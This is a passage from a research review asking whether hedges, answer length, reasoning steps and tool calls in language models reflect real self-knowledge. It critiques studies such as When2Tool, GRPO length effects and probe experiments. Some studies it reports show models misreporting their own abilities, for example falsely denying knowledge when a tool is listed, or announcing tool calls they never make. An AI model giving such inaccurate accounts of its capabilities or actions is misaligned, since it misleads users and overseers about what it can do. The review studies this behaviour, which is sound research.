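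Another possible cause is the training algorithm. GRPO, a common method for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, gives each answer an advantage $A$, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and divides it by the answer's length in tokens. With $A=-1$, each token of a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. The algorithm therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and rewards short right answers more. To write longer when it is likely to be wrong and shorter when it is likely to be right, a model still needs some cue to which case it is in, which could be as simple as the topic.

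Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division was not necessary for the gain. But the gain was small, and with Dr. GRPO about 70% of it came from two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. On NonambigQA, the AUROC only rose from below chance (0.434) to about chance (0.516).

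Althoubi disputes the claim that length is informative only in models trained to reason. The study covers eight models, with eight answers to each problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems with open answers, the AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the other models. The table also shows the AUROC on the other four benchmarks combined, which I calculated by subtracting each model's reported drop in AUROC from its MATH-500 figure.

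| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

Only the Gemma models can be used to test whether answer length is informative without reasoning training, because the Qwen3 models have had that training even when their reasoning is off. Althoubi describes the Gemma models as having had no reasoning training, but they are still tuned, and ordinary post-training often includes some reinforcement learning on maths, as it did for Tülu 3. The Gemma result shows that answer length can be informative in a model that isn't a reasoning model, but it provides little evidence about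 base models.

Althoubi attributes the conflict to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Competition problems need anything from a few lines to several pages of working, so length can track difficulty even in an ordinary model. Althoubi argues that response length hardly varies on the knowledge questions that Devic and colleagues mostly used. But all of Althoubi's open-ended problems were maths, so the open-ended and multiple-choice questions may have differed in subject as well as format.

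Devic and colleagues found that length became more informative on the *same* questions after reasoning training, and format cannot explain this either. A likely reason is that this training makes length vary. An ordinary model might answer every trivia question in one sentence, while a reasoning model writes a short trace for some and a long one for others. In the last column of the table, all four models with reasoning on score higher than all four without it, which fits this account. If so, length can be informative without reasoning training, but the training makes it more informative on tasks where ordinary answers are all about the same length.

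The length signal transferred poorly between tasks. Its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks, and it was the only one of four signals that got worse in every model. Faulty scoring is unlikely to explain these results, because Althoubi matched answers exactly, which largely avoids the bias against long answers that Cacioli had to correct.

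On some tasks, longer traces even go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.50 for its shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 for its longest. Most of the models tested showed a modest gain, although the correlation was significant in only two and below 0.2 in both. Perhaps a model that writes more finds more of the causal links in a text. Anyone who treated long traces as a sign of doubtful answers would have tended to doubt the better answers here.

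### Very long traces

The relation between length and accuracy is not always linear, and it differs between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 450 answers to MATH-500 problems from each of four reasoning models and sorted each model's answers by length into ten equal groups.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest group | Best group | Ninth group | Longest group | Average words, longest group |
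|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a very long trace is a sign of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, but mostly a matter of style in QwQ and Qwen3. The evidence for Qwen3 is less clear, because its accuracy fell from 100% in the second-shortest group to 68.9% in the ninth before recovering in the last. With only 45 answers in each group, the recovery could partly be chance.

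An output limit could also explain part of the contrast. Zhai and colleagues state a cap of 8,192 tokens per trace, but Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 *words*, which would not normally fit under that cap. Mathematical text often uses well over one token per word, so DeepSeek-R1's longest traces may have been close to the cap. If the cap cut off some of its traces before they reached an answer but did not apply to Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 would appear to fail on long traces even if it would have solved those problems with more tokens.

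Their stronger evidence about style comes from shortening traces. They took traces that had led to a right answer, cut each one after its first step, its second and so on, made the model answer immediately, and found the earliest cut that gave the right answer. On MATH-500, an average of 69% of DeepSeek-R1's steps and 91% of Qwen3's came after that point. In one trace about the domain of $\log x^2$, the first of 86 steps was enough. The method somewhat overstates how many steps were unnecessary, because a lucky early guess counts as success even if the model would have changed its mind. Still, the models evidently didn't need much of the length of these traces to reach the answer.

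Zhai and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the excess. In their model, a problem needs $K$ successful steps, each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. They claim that no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal, because one more attempt can only raise the chance of success.

The theorem is wrong as stated, because it holds only for a model that can't monitor its progress. A model that can tell when a step has succeeded could stop right after the $K$th success. It would always be right and would need $K/p$ attempts on average, or 6 if $K=3$ and $p=0.5$. However, even a model with perfect monitoring has no reason to stop there, because a hundred idle steps after the solution don't lower the reward. When training rewards only right answers, much of a response's length therefore depends on habit.

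### What adjusting for length removes

Longer texts have room for more hedges, so researchers often adjust for length before they interpret a hedge count. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part that length predicted. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts really measure length. That would also explain why Devic and colleagues could predict errors about as well by counting a single word, usually "maybe", as by measuring the length of the whole trace.

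Whether this conclusion follows depends on why the answers were long. Let $S$ be an uncertainty score computed from an answer, such as a hedge count, $L$ the answer's length and $E$ its degree of error, all scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between $S$ and $L$, 0.5 between $L$ and $E$, and 0.4 between $S$ and $E$. A regression that predicts error from both the score and the length gives

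$$\beta_S = \frac{0.4 - 0.8\times 0.5}{1-0.8^2} = 0, \qquad \beta_L = \frac{0.5-0.8\times 0.4}{1-0.8^2} = 0.5.$$

The score adds nothing once length is in the regression. But at least two processes would produce exactly these numbers. In the table, $U$ is the model's internal uncertainty, $T$ is a trained habit of writing at length on topics that happen to be harder, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

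| | Length | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty causes length | $L = U$ | $S = 0.8\,U + 0.6\,\varepsilon$ | $E = 0.5\,U + 0.87\,\eta$ |
| Training causes length | $L = T$ | $S = 0.8\,L + 0.6\,\varepsilon$ | $E = 0.5\,T + 0.87\,\eta$ |

If uncertainty causes length, the score reflects the model's internal state, and adjusting for length removes this real signal because length carries the same information. If training causes length instead, the score is unrelated to uncertainty and its correlation of 0.4 with error comes entirely from the topic. A researcher who didn't adjust for length would then report a false signal. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same correlations.

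Changing the length directly does separate the two cases. Suppose a researcher makes every answer one standard deviation longer without affecting the model's uncertainty. The score stays the same if it depends on uncertainty and rises by 0.8 if it depends on length.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in October 2026. They asked Gemma 4 to answer 24 easy questions, such as "What color is snow?", without reasoning, and recorded its answers. They then filled the space for reasoning with the sequence "1, 2, 3, …", at lengths of up to 20,000 tokens, and placed the same answer after it. At every length, they checked that the model itself would still give that answer.

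Uncertainty scores that sum over all tokens rose as the filler got longer, although the question and answer stayed the same. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the value for the filler, which is very predictable text. A score that Braun and colleagues read from the model's hidden state at the end of the reasoning changed only modestly and then levelled off. A long trace can therefore make a model look more or less certain, depending on the formula, even when its answer is the same.

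Their results on ordinary traces agree with this. Across three models and four benchmarks, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686. When they compared only traces of similar length, one of the scores summed over tokens lost 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, while average token entropy lost only 1.5. Length fell to 0.524, which is almost inevitable when the lengths hardly differ. Some measures of internal uncertainty therefore carry information beyond length.

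The counting experiment can't show whether uncertainty makes a model write more, because the researchers chose the length themselves. Testing that would require changing the model's uncertainty and measuring how much it writes. Braun and colleagues may have a tool for this, since they could make a model hesitate on simple questions by adding a direction for uncertainty to its hidden states.

Adjusting for length can also create a signal. For Gemma-3-12B, Althoubi's adjustment lowered the AUROC of hedge counts from 0.467 to 0.148. The likely reason is that the model rarely used hedging words. If the count is nearly always zero, subtracting a prediction based on length leaves little except length with its sign reversed. The low AUROC therefore may not mean that, among answers of the same length, those with more hedges were much more likely to be right.

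In at least one case, hedging was still associated with wrong answers after adjusting for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports regressions that control for trace length, model and problem. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, traces that led to right answers had 0.435 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than those that led to wrong answers (standard error 0.128). On a second set of problems, the difference was in the same direction but far from significant. Wrong answers there came with more repeated phrases instead.

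### Steps, checks and abandoned attempts

Comparing several answers by the same model to the same question controls for difficulty more strictly. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on maths and science questions. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, leaving only differences between attempts at the same question.

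In most of the models, longer attempts were more often wrong, and so were attempts in which review (checking, restating or going back over earlier work) made up a larger share of the text. For Claude 3.7 on maths, however, more review went with higher accuracy. Topic and difficulty cannot explain these correlations, because the attempts compared were at the same question.

Feng and colleagues then had a language model draw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned ones. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors in all ten models, more consistently than length or review did. They also sampled 64 answers to each problem from AIME 2025, a maths competition. Choosing the answer with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points compared with choosing at random.

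They also tested whether the abandoned branches caused errors. They took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there with and without that branch. Removing the last failed branch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b's from 16.5% to 27.3%. The effect may be smaller for failed branches in general, because they chose only traces that had gone wrong. They also did not remove equally long stretches of successful work for comparison, so some of the gain could come from shortening the text.

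These results suggest how length could predict errors without any self-knowledge. Following a wrong branch makes the output longer and the final answer more likely to be wrong. The model could still be monitoring its work if it abandoned the branch because something looked wrong. But a model trained on traces full of "wait" may also abandon branches by repeating that pattern, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

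*SELFDOUBT* (2026) argues that trace length is inconsistent across models and instead proposes a measure that weighs hedges against explicit self-checks, since checking may offset doubt. The results for review suggest caution, because more review went with lower accuracy in most models, at least when the question was held fixed.

Step counts depend on a model's writing style. Zhai and colleagues started a new step at blank lines and at words such as "Wait" and "However", so a model that uses these words more often gets a higher count. By this method, correct traces on MATH-500 averaged 21 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for Qwen3, although DeepSeek-R1 solved slightly more of the problems.

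Researchers need problems whose complexity they know exactly to test whether the length of written steps tracks the work a problem requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used mazes, which the standard search algorithm A* solves in a countable number of operations. They trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type, each with a written record of the search and the resulting path.

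On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. The relation disappeared on another type of maze. On grids with no walls, which should be the easiest, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation it needs. This is a good reason not to treat length as a measure of effort. Length could still be a sign of likely failure, because an unfamiliar maze is hard for this model. On the empty grids, very long traces and failure occurred together. A useful follow-up would test whether length separates solved from unsolved mazes of the same type.

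The model in that experiment had learned its steps by copying an algorithm, so the experiment also can't show how post-training changes the way a general model breaks up a problem. Researchers would need to give a base model and its tuned version the same prompts and compare their steps, but no such comparison seems to have been published. Using problems of known complexity would make the comparison much more informative, because it could show whether tuning adds steps only where the problem needs them or to every answer. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reflection in traces begins in pretraining and that reinforcement learning amplifies it, which would make post-training only part of the cause.

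## Experiments that give and withhold tools

Researchers can check a tool call more directly than a hedge or a long answer. They ask a question without tools to see whether the model fails, then ask it again with a calculator or search engine available to see whether the model uses it. A model that monitors its own ability should call tools mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. But models also learn to call tools in training, so a call, like a hedge, can be a trained habit rather than a sign of self-monitoring.

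### What tool training rewards

Tool training usually starts with example conversations that include correctly formatted calls and their results. The prompt gives each available tool's name, purpose and inputs. Reinforcement learning often follows, with a reward for a correct final answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models this way with a Python interpreter as the tool. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per competition maths problem.

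Rewarding only right answers does little to train a model to take its own ability into account. Let $p_0$ be the model's chance of being right without the tool and $p_1$ its chance with it. Calling the tool raises the expected reward whenever $p_1 > p_0$, however small the difference. If the tool never lowers the chance of a right answer, the model can maximize its expected reward by calling it every time, without estimating $p_0$.

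Zeng and colleagues then added a small cost. A right answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earned −1. A single call now pays only if

$$0.95\,p_1 - (1-p_1) \;>\; p_0 - (1-p_0), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_1 > 1.026\,p_0.$$

When $p_0$ is above 0.975, calling even a perfect tool lowers the expected reward, so the model gains by recognising questions it can almost certainly answer alone. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 calls on three maths test sets, compared with 5.1 under the ordinary reward, and its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Calls dropped most steeply on school maths, from 2.2 to 0.3. The model may have learned to estimate its own chance of answering correctly, or to treat school maths as easy.

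In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues estimated $p_0$ by having models attempt each question 1,024 times without tools. Models did not call tools less often on questions they could nearly always answer without them. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time, although its average on easy school maths is given as 0.56 elsewhere in the paper.

Tool training could affect the answers a model gives without tools in at least three ways. The model may keep trying to call tools out of habit. It may announce a call that it cannot make, such as "I will compute this with the calculator". A numbered list of steps may likewise be a plan for such calls. The model may also have learned stock phrases about lacking access, such as "I can't look that up". A researcher could take any of these as a sign that the model recognises its limits.

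These effects on no-tool answers are an inference. Zeng and colleagues counted tool calls during training, not the hedges, steps or words in answers written without tools, and the other experiments in this section don't compare such answers before and after tool training either. A direct test would be to give the same questions, without tools, to checkpoints from before and after tool training, then offer the tools and check whether the model calls them on the same questions that had drawn hedges, extra steps or long answers.

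### Tasks that need a tool and tasks that do not

When2Tool, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built in May 2026, has 18 environments, each with one type of task and the tools for it. The environments cover three reasons a model may need a tool: a calculation is too large, a fact is missing from what the model has learned, or a procedure has too many steps to trace reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, one easy task is to say when people first landed on the Moon, and one hard task is to say when the "Accord of Velmorath", which the researchers made up, was signed.

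Some of the sample answers printed in the paper are wrong. For example, "NWTPYE" shifted back by 11 letters spells CLIENT, not CIPHER. But most of the answers used for scoring must be right, because the best models scored about 94% with tools.

Sun and colleagues tested six models with five prompts, which required tools, gave no guidance on when to use them, allowed them only if necessary, described them as expensive, or forbade them. With the neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about 75% of easy tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues also describe Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls as overuse, but it solved only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so it may have needed many of those calls.

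A model may keep calling tools even when told not to. On 450 tasks that each chain three steps, Llama-3.1-8B made 1,005 tool calls with the neutral prompt and 639 when the prompt told it not to use tools.

Averaged over the six models, describing tools as expensive removed 0.55 calls per easy task, 0.47 per medium task and 0.35 per hard task. The models gave up more calls where they mattered less, though they also gave up many that they needed. Sun and colleagues argue that discouraging tool use reduces calls indiscriminately, because each saved call lowers accuracy more on hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on hard tasks and 17.3 on easy ones for each call saved per task. However, a dropped call is likely to lower accuracy more on a hard task simply because the tool is needed more often there, so the number of dropped calls is a better measure of how well models choose.

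Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote that it would call tools but never produced a valid call. Its calls on 2,250 tasks fell from 4,377 to zero, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored across the whole benchmark without tools. To find out whether these statements reflect any self-knowledge, researchers would have to compare how often the model makes them on tasks it can and cannot solve alone.

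The opposite mismatch also occurred in another experiment, in which Sun and colleagues started each reply with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. They chose the sentence using a prediction of whether the task required a tool. At the setting that most favoured direct answers, Llama-3.3-70B still made 2,804 calls. When the researchers used the same predictions to force the format of a direct answer or a call, it made only 366. The model must often have called a tool right after a sentence saying that it didn't need one. The Qwen models followed the sentence much more closely, so how well a statement about tools predicts what a model does depends on the model.

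### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty

Sun and colleagues made the predictions with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. They ran 900 tasks without tools and labelled a tool as necessary whenever the model failed. They then trained the probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, including 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had stopped calling tools altogether when told to reason first. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools.

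The probe could also be detecting how hard the task looks. Difficulty level alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.74, based on the average no-tool accuracy at each level reported in the first section. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.96 within single levels, but each level mixes 15 types of task. If a model failed 95% of the tasks in half of the types and 10% in the other half, the type alone would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.93.

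The probe did less well on ordinary factual questions. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was 0.95 on When2Tool but between 0.68 and 0.80 on six other question sets. Retraining the probe on each set gave AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.84. Seo and colleagues' text encoder reached a similar range using the questions alone. The models and questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the encoder's result shows that an AUROC in this range is possible without reading a model's internal state.

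As one control for difficulty, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to separate easy from hard tasks, without using data on which ones the model had failed. When each probe guided the model's tool calls, the original gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task at one threshold, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. The original probe's small advantage could come from information specific to the model. But the difficulty probe was trained on a third fewer examples, none of medium difficulty, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the original probe may still depend on surface cues.

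A stronger control would be a text-only classifier like Seo and colleagues', trained on the same labels. If it did as well as the probe, there would be no reason to infer self-knowledge from the hidden states. Researchers could also test the probe on products of the same length, as suggested earlier for hedges. Number size could not explain the probe's success there, but the digits still could, because some make multiplication easier than others. So it would also help to check whether the probe predicts this model's failures better than another model's.

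### Which calls a particular model needs

Cheng and colleagues also judged tool necessity separately for each model, using the strict rule described earlier. A tool counts as necessary if the model fails at least one of ten runs without it. They then offered four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. They counted a mismatch when a model called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed. On arithmetic, the lowest mismatch rate among the four models was 26.5% and the highest was 54.0%. On the factual questions, the rates were between 30.8% and 41.8%.

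The table breaks down the arithmetic results. The AUROC values come from applying the first section's formula for yes-or-no signals to the counts, with a tool call as the signal. The last column gives the mismatch rate of a model that never called a tool.

| Model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | AUROC of calling | Mismatch | Mismatch with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 0.66 | 41.7% | 14.4% |
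| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 0.58 | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 0.56 | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 0.47 | 54.0% | 52.1% |

The mismatch rate combines a model's sensitivity to its need for a tool with its threshold for calling one. Qwen3-8B had a much higher rate than Qwen3-4B because it called too often, even though its calls were a better guide to what it needed. Three of the four models would have had fewer mismatches on arithmetic if they had never called a tool. The same was true of all four on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC of calling was between 0.53 and 0.61.

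The strict rule also inflates some of these mismatches. A model that gets a problem right nine times out of ten has good reason to answer directly, but under the rule a direct answer counts as a missed tool call. The share of arithmetic problems for which Llama-3.1-8B was counted as needing a tool rose from 33.9% with five runs to 43.8% with fifteen.

Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to find out why tool calls tracked need so poorly. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other predicted whether it would call one. The first kind predicted need better on arithmetic than on factual questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation between its predictions and the true labels was at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested for arithmetic, but at only 40% for TruthfulQA. Their explanation is that the difficulty of a long expression is visible in its text, while that of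 a factual question mostly is not. If so, part of the arithmetic signal probably reflects visible difficulty, and the weaker signal on factual questions is the better candidate for self-knowledge.

Each probe defines a direction in the hidden states, one for "tool needed" and one for "tool called". Near the point where the model produces its next token, the two directions were almost at right angles. In the final layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the cosine of the angle between them was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, in which the model represents the need for a tool but does not call one.

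Right angles alone don't show that need and calling are unrelated. For probe directions $\mathbf{w}_c$ and $\mathbf{w}_a$ and hidden states with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance of the two readings is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{w}_c^{\top}\mathbf{h},\, \mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}_c^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_a.$$

Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still give correlated readings. For example, if a hidden state has just two numbers with a correlation of 0.8, and each probe reads one of them, the probes' directions are perpendicular but their readings correlate at 0.8. Most pairs of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also close to perpendicular. The weak relation between actual tool calls and the need for tools is more direct evidence of a gap than the angle between the probes.

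Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to force or block tool calls on questions that were not in its training data. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but most of that improvement could come from calling less, since never calling would give about 14%. For Llama-3.1-8B, mismatches fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, far below the roughly 41% from never calling. The probe clearly helped predict which problems Llama would fail, though the signal could have come from either self-knowledge or surface features of the problem.

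Adding the "tool called" direction to the hidden states or subtracting it reversed between 94.5% and 100% of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic in the two models tested, which shows that the direction influences whether a model calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues have no such evidence for "tool needed", because they see no output that would reliably reveal the model's internal state. A follow-up could test the link between tool necessity and the three signals directly by pushing a model along the "tool needed" direction in a no-tool run and checking whether it hedges more, adds steps or writes longer answers.

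### The same question with a useless tool

An experiment can rule out difficulty as an explanation by keeping the question fixed and changing only the tools. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions in ten subject areas and paired each with a related tool that could not answer it. One question was which planet is closest to the Sun, paired with a tool that looks up current astronomical data. Six models answered each question without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool after a successful call for another question in the same conversation.

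| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool available | Right, after an earlier call | Called the available tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% |

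Overall, the share of right answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the useless tool was available. Unnecessary calls may explain much of the drop for Llama, which called the tool on three quarters of the questions, but they can't explain Flash-Lite's 76-point drop, because it called the tool on fewer than 8% of the questions.

Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied to the same question that it could only provide weather information. This reply was false, though someone who saw only that reply might take it for an honest statement of the model's limits. The model and the question were the same, so neither a lack of knowledge nor the question's difficulty can explain the change. A model's statement about what it can do may therefore depend on the tools listed in its prompt rather than on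 what it knows.

Of these experiments, this one provides the closest example of a stock remark about missing access, but the remark appeared when a tool was present. Without a tool, Flash-Lite answered nearly everything, so the experiment does not show that tool training leaves such remarks in no-tool answers. It also did not include versions of the models from before tool training, so it cannot show that this training caused the denials.

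An earlier tool call helped on some questions and hurt on others. Of the 2,945 answers that were right without a tool, 1,056 were wrong when the tool was available. After an earlier call, 410 of those were right again, but 232 answers that had stayed right with the tool available were wrong. Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

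A short instruction reversed most of the drop in accuracy by telling the models that tools were optional and did not limit the questions they could answer. With the useless tool available, average accuracy rose to 88.0%. For gpt-oss-20b, however, the instruction also reduced tool use on questions that needed the tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%, which suggests that it partly lowered the model's general readiness to call tools.

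Researchers can set up a no-tool test by leaving tools out of the prompt, as Paturi and colleagues did, or by listing the tools and forbidding their use, as in one of Sun and colleagues' prompts. A model may write quite differently in the two cases, so researchers who count hedges should report which setup they used.

### Asking a model whether it needs help

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' reported need for help with their actual need. They asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning tools. They judged actual need by the quality of the model's answer without tools, and they recorded whether the model called a tool when it had the choice. The main task was to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, with web search available.

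When the models could choose whether to search, Mistral 3.1 24B never did, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30% of the entities, and Llama 3.2 3B searched for all of them. Choosing the better answer for each entity in hindsight, with or without search, would have required searching for 39% to 61% of them, depending on the model. A model that always or never searches cannot be using information about individual questions to decide, even if it has that information.

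The models' stated need for tools did not consistently predict their tool calls. The two mostly matched for GPT-OSS-120B but not for Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help. This comes close to testing whether the wording of an answer given without tools predicts later tool calls. But the models were asked directly about their knowledge, which is different from hedging unprompted while answering another question.

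A model that needs help may still have a good reason not to call a tool, because the tool may not help. When GPT-OSS-120B could search, factual accuracy improved for 154 of the 350 descriptions that had been weak or middling without search, but fell for 48 of the 150 strong ones. Some of that decline is probably regression to the mean, since an answer that scores very well once will tend to score lower on a second attempt, with or without a search. A second run without the tool would show how much of the decline was due to the search.

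Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the models' hidden states whether they truly needed a tool. For most models, the network was more accurate than the models' own statements. A probe had a similar advantage in Sun and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, it gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a method based on the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether it could manage without tools.

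These comparisons favour the trained predictors because they learned from hundreds of examples of the model's mistakes, while the model judged itself without that feedback. A predictor could do better just by learning which types of question the model usually fails, and an outside observer could learn that too.

Asking a model about tools can change what it does. When Cheng and colleagues had models say whether a tool was necessary before answering, the replies were poor guides to true need. On arithmetic, the correlation between the two was only 0.07 to 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every factual question. The models then mostly acted in line with their replies. As a result, 18% to 49% of their decisions about whether to call a tool differed from those they had made without being asked. A model's stated need can therefore predict a tool call because the model acts consistently with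 what it said, even when the statement is a poor measure of its ability.

### Reading and training a sense of need

Some researchers have tried to use or improve whatever sense a model has of when it needs a tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method called MeCo in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. They had another language model write questions and short answers about whether each one required a tool. They then used the hidden states of the model under study to extract a direction meant to represent metacognition. When the model answers "Yes" or "No" to using a tool, MeCo uses the strength of the signal along this direction to decide whether to accept the answer. With a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on tool decisions from 58.3% to 74.0%.

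Fine-tuning the model on 4,000 examples from GPT-4-turbo raised accuracy further, to 80.8% without MeCo. But the correct decision for each question in the benchmark is the same for every model, so a model can score well by learning that questions about today's weather need a tool and questions about grammar don't, without any information about its own ability. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a test of whether a supplied tool suited the question, from 80.3% to 61.0% in one model and from 55.7% to 53.0% in another.

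Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, used GPT-4o to split more than 3,000 questions into steps, mark which steps needed a tool, and write a reason for each decision. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models on these examples to do the same. The models' tool use fell by 24% and their performance rose by more than 37%.

The training was useful, but it also made decomposition a poor sign of self-knowledge in these models. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one learned the same division between steps that need a tool and steps that don't, although they probably fail on different steps. If the smaller model writes that it knows a fact and needn't search, it may only be repeating the kind of judgement GPT-4o made. Researchers could check this by taking the tools away. If a model's written judgements depend on its own ability, the model should fail more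 often on steps it marks as needing a tool than on similar steps it doesn't mark.

Sun and colleagues instead matched the training examples to what each model could already do. Where a model had solved a task without tools, they trained it on its own direct answer, and where it had failed, on a successful attempt with tools. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 89.2% to 91.3%, but its total tool calls barely changed, from 2,118 to 2,140. Training on 6,000 examples instead of 900 did not reduce calls either. Calls may have shifted from easy tasks to hard ones, which the totals would not show.

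## Experiments that train models to express uncertainty

Researchers can also train a model to word its answers differently, using examples matched to what that model knows. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues credit the first such experiment to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who trained GPT-3 to add phrases like "high confidence" to its answers based on how likely each answer was to be right.

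Later methods differ mainly in where the training labels come from. Some use the correctness of the model's answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports that about 1,000 graded answers are enough to improve the calibration and AUROC of a model's confidence. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers per trivia question from Llama-2-7b-chat and trained it to decline the question unless all ten were correct. Other methods use disagreement among the model's own answers. The two kinds of label conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because correctness labels would train it to express doubt and disagreement labels would train it to express certainty.

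### Is a trained hedge self-knowledge?

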